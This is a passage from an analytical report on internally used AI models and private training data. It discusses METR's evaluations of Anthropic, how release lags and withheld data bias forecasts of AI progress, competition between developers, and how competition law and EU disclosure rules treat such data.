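METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied substantially on other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science.

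That last argument, from a lack of public reports, is good evidence about a public release, but it wouldn't be evidence about a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained on its own research code and that only staff could use. Nothing in the review suggests that such a version exists, but it isn't clear whether the conclusion would cover one. The conclusion applies to Opus 4.6 and "less capable" models, which assumes that models can be ranked by capability. A specialised version might be better than Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's own research and worse at almost everything else.

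The review was also partly out of date when it appeared, because it explicitly excluded Mythos Preview, which METR had begun testing in March. Readers in May learned about the risk from a model that was no longer Anthropic's strongest.

### Closer access since October

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand about them. It gives training information as an example of something too commercially sensitive for Anthropic to publish. An evaluator would need this kind of information to learn about withheld data.

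Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With this access, evaluators could in principle watch a model work on the company's own code, which none of METR's earlier tests allowed. Tests on private code are hard for anyone else to repeat, and EconoTimes also cites a warning from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

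Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic had given up its veto but kept the right to redact sensitive findings. Some reviews were still governed by the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published five days after the announcement. That review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report.

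Redactions can still leave the public knowing less than the evaluator. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the estimates of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in the public and private versions of the company's own August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

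The public version would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version and much other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Reasons to worry less

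Most internal models become public within weeks or months, and outsiders can then test them. For example, the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR examined in September led to a release in November. Outside estimates of such models lag, but testing after release can correct them. The delay still matters because a company may use a model heavily in the weeks before anyone else can test it. Waiting also does not close a gap caused by data withheld from the public release.

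Risk reports offer a more direct answer because companies can base them on internal evidence. Engineers who use a specialised model every day will notice that it handles their code well, even if they don't know what it was trained on. In a 2025 pilot, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report meant to cover existing models and future ones within a stated scope. METR (2025) also planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, which would keep reviews from ending with the latest public release.

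How much this helps depends on the evidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The February survey shows how limited the remaining evidence can be. Anthropic's August report also covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it appeared, and Mowshowitz considers a month a long time at the current pace.

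Specialised training can also make a model worse at other tasks, as Gemini for Google's result on Humanity's Last Exam suggests. A developer's internal model could therefore be weaker than its public release on many of the tasks outsiders worry about.

But the developer has both models and can use whichever does better. With the same tools, its capability on a set of tasks D is at least

max(S_int(D), S_pub(D))

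so losses in the specialised model don't reduce what the company can do. The public score is a lower limit on the developer's capability, while an argument that a risk is low needs an upper limit. How far apart the two are depends on the risk. Training on a company's build system is unlikely to teach a model much virology, so for biological weapons the public release remains a fair guide, provided that evaluators can test it without safeguards and the developer hasn't trained another model on hazardous data. For sabotage and automated research, the tasks that matter are the ones on which the specialised model is most likely to be ahead.

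## How withheld data distorts forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters usually plot successive models' scores against their release dates and extend the line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes the default method, which keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier release. Models that are never released are missing from such a chart, and those released late appear too far to the right. Either can make a developer's progress look slower than it is. Withheld training data adds another error, which later releases do not correct.

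### How a release lag changes the trend

Let I(t) be the score of a developer's best internal model at time t, and P(t) the score of its best public release. Suppose the public release always matches the best internal model from some time earlier. That lag, L, can itself change, so

P(t) = I(t − L(t))

and the slope of the public trend is

P′(t) = I′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the two trends have the same slope, so a forecaster will underestimate how good the internal model is but will get its rate of progress right. If the lag is growing, she will get both wrong.

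Suppose the internal index rises 20 points a year, and the lag grows from one month to four over one year. The lag grows by three months in twelve, so L′ is 0.25 and the public index rises 20 × 0.75 = 15 points a year. The public release trails by 1.7 points at the start of the year and 6.7 at the end. If a forecaster mistakes the public trend for the internal one and extends it for two years from the end of that year, while internal progress continues at 20 points a year, her forecast will be about 17 points too low. The existing gap accounts for 6.7 points of the error, and the underestimated rate of progress accounts for the other 10.

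A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is. If the developer cuts the lag back from four months to one over the following year, the public trend rises 25 points, and a forecaster could mistake quicker releases for faster research. A growing lag can also hide a real acceleration. If internal progress doubles to 40 points a year while the lag grows by six months a year, the public trend still rises 20 points a year.

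### Why waiting does not close a data gap

If public releases trail internal models by a constant lag L, they eventually match each internal score, because P(t + L) = I(t). Outsiders can then correct the dates on the chart if someone tells them when each internal model was ready.

Now suppose that private training data adds d points to the internal model's score on certain tasks. If A(t) is the score it would get without that data, the internal model gets A(t) + d. Once the lag has passed, the public release gets

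P(t + L) = A(t) = I(t) − d

The public release is still d points short of the earlier internal score, and its successors will lack the data too. If progress is 20 points a year, the lag is three months and d is 6, the developer is 11 points ahead on these tasks, with 5 points from the lag and 6 from the withheld data. Public models will pass the old internal score through general progress about 3.6 months later than the lag alone would predict, but by then the developer could have trained a newer model on its private data and moved ahead again.

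If the gap d between internal and public scores stays constant, both scores rise at the same rate. If d grows by 4 points a year, perhaps because the company keeps collecting better logs, internal scores on these tasks rise by 24 points a year while public scores rise by 20, for as long as d keeps growing at that rate.

The size of the error depends on what is being forecast. On a general index where the affected tasks count for 5%, the 6 points become 0.3, which is less than a week of progress in this example. A forecast of when AI will automate one developer's own research could be off by much more, because that work consists largely of the affected tasks. Private data could also make an internal model a better research assistant, which may help the developer improve all its models faster. Its public releases would then improve faster too, but outsiders couldn't tell why from the releases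 alone.

### Estimates of the release lag

The known lags between a model's internal use and its public release vary too much to treat as a constant. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The general public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, only in June, a lag of roughly three months, and Fable 5 still passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, so its lag can't be measured.

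Forecasters can also express a gap in scores as time. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay replotted a chart from METR's November assessment of Anthropic and found that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. That gap is three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year, but six weeks at the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic had measured up to Claude Opus 4.6. The conversion therefore depends on the rate of progress, which forecasters are trying to estimate. It also doesn't measure how long a release takes. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each internal model and its public counterpart are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, the difference arose in later training.

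### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

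Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and as Brinsa notes, METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment's scores are therefore Anthropic's own measurements, which METR analysed. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date most employees gained access. This is a good way to remove the lag, because it puts every model on the chart at about the time it could first affect the company's research.

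The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared its rate of increase before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
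| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two METR cautions that also suggest a lower number: Anthropic had progressed comparatively slowly before October 2025, and its newer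 models may be overfitted to the benchmarks.

Based partly on evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for this split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it among themselves. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave these answers little weight.

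According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that Anthropic redacted included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

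The assessment does not isolate training data as a cause. METR compared Anthropic's models over time. Measuring the effect of withheld data would require comparing two otherwise similar models, one trained with the data and one without. Better data could be one of the factors other than AI assistance. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", which could be data, a new training method or something else. AECI is also too broad an index to reveal a gap confined to Anthropic's own code.

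### How unreleased models changed the trend

In April 2026, a forecaster who had only Anthropic's public releases would have concluded that the trend had not changed. Anthropic had fitted a straight line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. According to a company statement in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's new public model, Opus 4.7, was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the error bars. The restricted Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the old trend.

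It was too early to tell from Opus 4.7's position whether Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research by much, though one commenter on that post concluded that it probably had not. As dprkay argues, researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and what they discover with it must go through another round of training before it affects a score.

Even after Mythos-class models became public, their scores were consistent with either a single jump, after which Anthropic returned to its old pace, or a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump, but thinks the internal models rule it out. He reports that including these internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. Brinsa similarly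 reports METR's view that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. A forecast depends far more on whether it assumes a jump or a faster pace. Starting from the old line, a jump of 5.8 points followed by two years at the old rate of 13.6 points a year gives a rise of 33 points. Two years at 1.9 times the old rate gives about 52.

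dprkay found that a mixture also fits the chart well, with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. If the faster pace began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the figure is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The chart has few points and wide error bars, so it can't settle the matter, and the evidence that might do so is largely redacted.

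### From a growth rate to a forecast

Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why small errors in the slope become large ones when forecasters use it to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

In her model, a developer's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so the two growth rates add:

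g = g_compute + g_methods

If overall progress becomes a times as fast while compute grows at its old rate, the methods must improve faster by a factor of

a + (a − 1) × g_compute / g_methods

Suppose compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much to progress as better methods did. Doubling the overall pace of progress then requires methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's range. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

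If we replace 2 with 1.4, METR's figure across developers, labour rises only about threefold in the same calculation. So a forecaster whose slope was off by less than a third would misjudge AI's effect on researchers by a factor of two or three.

Cotra then considers what happens if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. An extrapolation she calls naive reaches superintelligence within a year. It depends on METR's attribution of most of the acceleration to AI, and the reasons for that attribution are redacted. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also thinks it is unclear how far results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work.

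### Google's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

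This is useful evidence because Google also has the best-documented internal model trained on its own code, Gemini for Google. If such training were enough to transform AI research, Google's index should have shown some sign of it. But Google's trial of the model measured how developers used the code it generated, not whether AI research went faster, and nobody outside Google knows how much its AI researchers rely on it. The two developers' reports also differ because Google assessed itself on its own index, while METR analysed Anthropic's data from outside.

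Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, has since sounded less sceptical. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google may have sped up since October, or he may have been counting help that was considered too small to be significant in the October report. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but this one makes Google a less convincing counterexample.

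Without companies' internal data, outsiders can also overestimate AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's work for their own staff. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR's time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, was more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied.

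Real work is messier than a benchmark, so some of this difference is expected. Its size suggests that correcting for hidden models while taking benchmark results at face value could make a forecast less accurate. Training on a company's own code should make a model better at that company's tasks. If the models behind these figures had such training, it did not come close to making up the difference.

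### Whether more models will stay internal

Many researchers expect the lag to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Ten expected such models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer.

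The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews cited limited compute, since a company can't use the same chips both to serve customers and to run its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. However, participants in ten interviews described financial pressure to release models, because companies need revenue and have to impress investors. Participants in seven interviews mentioned possible government intervention.

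The sample is small and probably not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The researchers used Claude to sort the answers about release into categories. The reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages, and the financial reason has held up fairly well, since Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to paying customers.

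If a company stopped releasing its best models altogether, its lag would grow by a month every month (L′ = 1), and the public trend would be flat however fast the company was advancing. A participant described a more likely outcome, in which a company keeps its strongest model and sells cheaper ones distilled from it. The public trend would then keep rising without showing how far ahead the original was.

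Safety has since become another reason to hold models back. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the newest models can be released safely, and that people at both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

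Outsiders may still learn about unreleased models from the models' output. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Such a proof shows remarkable ability, but it gives forecasters no score to plot. Companies also have little reason to publicise the problems their models failed to solve.

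## Private training data and competition between developers

A developer with a better method usually loses its lead once rivals work out something similar. Private data might let it keep renewing the lead, because rivals can't copy the data. How far this happens depends on how much the data adds each time and how much of the benefit reaches the products the developer sells.

### The feedback loop

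A company trains an internal model on its own code and engineering logs. The model speeds up the company's engineers, who then produce more code and logs, including records of what they did with the model's suggestions. The company trains its next internal model on this material too, which its rivals cannot buy or inspect.

Google has documented each part of this loop. It trained Gemini on the company's own code, found that developers kept more of the resulting model's output, and trains on records of which edits its engineers accept, reject or rewrite. But nobody has published a measurement of how much a second round of this training adds, so further rounds could speed up improvement or soon stop adding much.

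Extra volume alone probably adds very little. In Google's 11-week test of suggested build repairs, developers who had the tool submitted about 2% more changes. Suppose that each tenfold increase in data is worth 5 points on some internal test (an invented figure). Then 2% more data is worth

5 × log₁₀(1.02) ≈ 0.04 points

The loop matters more if the work produces a new kind of record. Before engineers used AI agents, there were no logs of an agent's mistakes on Google's build system or of what the engineer typed to correct them. A company can collect many such records only if many of its staff use the model for real work.

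Rivals can't buy Google's logs, but they can get substitutes. OpenAI reportedly asked contractors for real documents from previous jobs, and Anthropic may train on coding sessions that customers agree to share. Neither source would teach a model about Google's libraries, but rivals don't need that knowledge. Sessions from engineers at many companies might even be better than Google's logs for training a product that has to work in all kinds of codebases.

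### When the logs contain a rival's output

Staff at AI companies also use other companies' models, which can make their logs unsuitable as training data. The Information reviewed internal guidelines that strictly limit how engineers in one Meta division use two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output could end up in Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

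The worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, and a log of an engineer's work with Claude Code contains a lot of Claude's output. Meta can't easily stop using these tools for now. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the newsletter writer Liberty (2026), cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

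A company whose engineers prefer a rival's tool has to choose between getting more done now and collecting records it can safely train on. Google bans most of its staff from using Claude Code and Codex, reportedly for security, but the ban also keeps most of Google's logs free of rivals' output.

### How the gains could reach public products

Even if Google can't release the models it trains on its own code, it could pass on some of what they can do.

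One way to pass the internal model's gains to a public model is distillation. Google could have the internal model solve problems in public code, then test the answers, discard any that mention internal systems, and train a public model on the rest. No developer cited here has said that it does this with a model trained on withheld code. The gains may also be small, since Gemini for Google's average lead on coding benchmarks was just under 3%.

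The internal model could also write synthetic training examples. It might recreate the pattern of a real build failure and its repair with an invented library. Google has generated training examples from its private records, but it used the documented ones to train its internal model. Their use in a public model is conjecture.

A developer could use even less private material by modelling training tasks on its internal work. If its engineers notice that a model keeps failing at large code migrations, they can set up similar migrations in open-source code, with an automatic check, and use them for reinforcement learning. The public model would not be trained on any of the company's own code. This would be hard to detect from outside, and no source cited here documents it.

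The claim that private training data speeds up research has the most support, because Google has made a similar claim. Business Today (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the use of internal coding tools "has been turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". In that statement, the spokesperson gave no figures and didn't say whether those tools run on models trained on Google's code. TechRadar describes the idea that better internal tools lead to better public models as only theoretical.

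A more concrete example comes from OpenAI, though it has no known link to withheld data. Liberty reports that Codex, running on the model GPT-6 Astra, wrote software for OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a language model, this software ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. A speedup like that can make a service cheaper or quicker for customers, even if they never use the model that wrote the software.

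### Google's lag

Google's experience suggests that private code does not give a developer a decisive lead. Google has one of the world's largest code repositories, and its engineers have had models trained on it since at least 2024. Yet in April 2026, Google's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information.

They may have been comparing Claude with Google's public models, in which case their opinion reveals little about the internal ones. That objection applies less to a Bloomberg report from the same week, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* (2026), in which three former employees said that some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code. Those teams presumably had access to Google's internal models and still found a use for Claude,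 which had never trained on Google's code.

A model's general skill can matter more than its familiarity with a codebase. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning the ability to carry out long tasks. Suppose private training raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 93%. On eight-step tasks, its completion rate would rise from 43% to 56%, but a rival's model with no such training and a 95% success rate per step would complete 66%.

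Bloomberg's sources mostly blamed the way Google was organised. It had spread Gemini's coding abilities over half a dozen differently branded products, and several divisions were pushing AI coding in different ways. Researchers who wanted to move fast clashed with senior engineers who had strict standards for code. Engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into capacity limits, because teams were competing for computing power. These limits would also slow the feedback loop, since an engineer who can't run the model leaves no record of using it. At the time, AI wrote about half of Google's code and nearly all of Anthropic's, according to company figures that Android Authority cites.

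Google has since caught up on at least one public measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon second on its index of coding agents in October, with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 62, and noted that Google had "historically underperformed" in this area. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave 59 points to Gemini 4 Neon and 58 each to Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 had scored 62 in October, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Each company's model ran in that company's own coding tool, so the index measures the tools as well as the models.

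Some people doubt that the gap has closed. In *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, Schoon (2026) reported complaints that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than people would expect from its scores. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, and called Neon an impressive improvement that people still overrate.

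Private data could have contributed to the recovery through any of the routes above. But Google had also formed a team to fix this weakness and was spending more on compute, and either would explain the improvement without private data.

### Where specialised data did beat general models

The clearest evidence that a model trained on private data can beat a stronger general model comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, tested models on six tasks that its investors find trivial, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task, and in the mid-70s when it included instructions written by Bridgewater's experts. The best model reached 78.2% with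 those instructions. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as GPT-5.5.

Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on examples with labels from its own experts. Thinking Machines' version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* shows how much depended on the training method:

| Model | Average accuracy |
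|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best general model, expert-written prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen, Bridgewater's full method | 84.7% |

The final model made 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. But Qwen trained with a standard method still did worse than a well-prompted general model. The full method had three main improvements, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy to 75% or less, so private data was not enough without people who knew how to train on it.

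Label quality also mattered, as models trained on the labels Bridgewater first bought from non-experts did poorly. Bridgewater then trained a model on those labels and sent its experts only the examples where the model disagreed with the label. This saved the experts time and suggests that their judgement was the scarce resource. Bridgewater's investors also supplied the correct answers for the test, so the score measures agreement with Bridgewater, and another fund might gain much less from the same model.

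*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a similar result for judging management research. Four models fine-tuned on records of institutions' past judgements scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, while leading general models averaged 31.1% and a majority vote of human experts scored 41.6%. The same models without this training did no better than chance, so their lead must have come from the training. The best of the four had only about 4 billion parameters.

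A specialist developer can also outperform competitors without private documents to consult. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 220 investment research questions and let them use only public data. The in-house system from Samaya, the researchers' own company, scored 56.0%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that the software around a model strongly affected the quality of its answers.

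These results support the claim that specialised data gives its owner an advantage on the owner's own tasks, but they are weaker evidence that such data gives one AI developer an advantage over another. Bridgewater was competing with general models on its own work, and thousands of other companies hold data that no AI developer has.

### Early access is a different advantage

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. His remark is informal and about his own company's product, but it is unusually direct.

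The advantage he described came from having the model first. It ended when customers got Astra too, although OpenAI kept whatever it had built in the meantime. If OpenAI had trained a special version on its own code and withheld it, releasing ordinary Astra would not have ended the advantage.

Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to rivals. A simple model separates this question from the effect of exclusive data. Let Gₙ be a developer's lead in one generation of models. Then

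Gₙ₊₁ = (1 + c − s) Gₙ + d

where c is the share by which the lead grows because the developer uses its current model to build the next one, s is the share that rivals recover, and d is what exclusive data adds afresh each time. With early access alone, d is zero. If c is 0.3 and s is 0.5, a lead of 10 points falls to 8, then 6.4, and fades away. If exclusive data adds 2 points per generation, the lead holds at 10, because d / (s − c) = 2 / 0.2. If c is larger than s, the lead grows with or without the data.

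Nobody has measured c or s. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a significantly stronger model that it had not released, so a developer can renew its head start without any private data. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were also using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, though Liberty notes that this doesn't mean their research was going 3.1 times as fast.

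### Barrier to entry or ordinary investment

The largest developers have tens of thousands of engineers producing logs every day, while a new company starts with none. It can buy chips and hire researchers, but it can't buy Google's twenty-five years of code reviews. Customers and regulators would struggle to notice the advantage growing because they can't test the models that have it. If private records help a model do AI research, they could indirectly improve everything the developer sells.

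On the other hand, companies have long built tools around their own code and kept both to themselves. Training a model on that code need not be expensive, as Meta's four days of training on 128 chips and Bridgewater's use of a downloadable model suggest. Much of what the model learns has no value outside the company. Training a model on Google's build rules helps Google's engineers work faster, but it doesn't make Gemini better for a customer who uses different rules. Forcing a company to share its code would expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and give it less reason to keep good records.

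The evidence favours treating training on private source code as ordinary investment. The measured lead in general coding is small, and Google had that lead while its own staff were turning to Claude. Private records of AI research are a more serious worry, because the skills a model could learn from them would be useful for making any model.

### Exclusive data in competition law

Competition law mostly lets companies keep private training data to themselves. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but a monopoly won with a better product is legal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist can generally choose whom it deals with, and warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. In the best-known exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three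 of Aspen's four ski areas stopped selling a joint ticket it had offered for years with the owner of the fourth, apparently giving up profit to hurt its rival. A developer that has never shared its data differs from that company because it has no such arrangement to end.

European law goes further, because Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and refusing to supply a rival can count as abuse. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), the rival must show that it can't compete without access, that the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from it, and that the dominant company has no good justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court relaxed the first requirement for platforms that a dominant company built for others to use. Google built its repository for its own staff, so the stricter test would probably apply.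 A claimant would then have to explain why it can't compete without Google's code when Anthropic made better coding tools without it.

Courts sometimes order companies to share data, but usually to undo some other wrong. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on users' searches, after finding that Google had protected its search monopoly with illegal distribution deals. The EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. Neither the ruling nor the Act would cover code that a company's own engineers wrote.

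Cutting off an existing customer carries more legal risk than never supplying one. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew much of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a coding startup, depended on, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. That withdrawal is closer to *Aspen Skiing*, but a claimant would still have to prove monopoly power, which is difficult while several developers sell competing models. Anyone who challenged the contract terms that ban distillation would face the same difficulty.

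Competition authorities are more likely to examine private training data when one company buys another, because they can then consider the combined data before anyone has abused it. In 2020, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, only after Google promised not to use Fitbit's health data for advertising. An AI developer that bought a software company for its code and engineering logs could face similar questions.

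## What disclosure rules require and where they stop

Competition law gives outsiders little access to private training data, but lawmakers can still require a developer to disclose that it has used some. Suppose a developer pretrains a model and copies the checkpoint. It trains one copy further on its own source code and engineering logs, and only its staff can use that copy. It releases the other copy to the public without that training. Does the developer have to tell anyone that the two models were trained on different data?

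As of December 2026, none of the laws and codes discussed here clearly requires it to. The EU's rules come closest, but only if internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary has headings for public datasets, data from other companies, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A company's own code would presumably go under "other".

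Each summary covers a model on the market, so the developer in the test case can truthfully leave out its code. The developer would have to publish a second summary, listing the code, only if the internal model also counted as "placed on the market".

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that most internal models in everyday use would fall under the EU AI Act. The Act applies to models only once a provider places them on the market, but it applies to AI systems (a model plus the software that makes it usable) as soon as a provider puts them into service, which includes supplying them "for own use". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through an editor or other tools, so the model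 is already part of a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption covers using AI to speed up commercial development.

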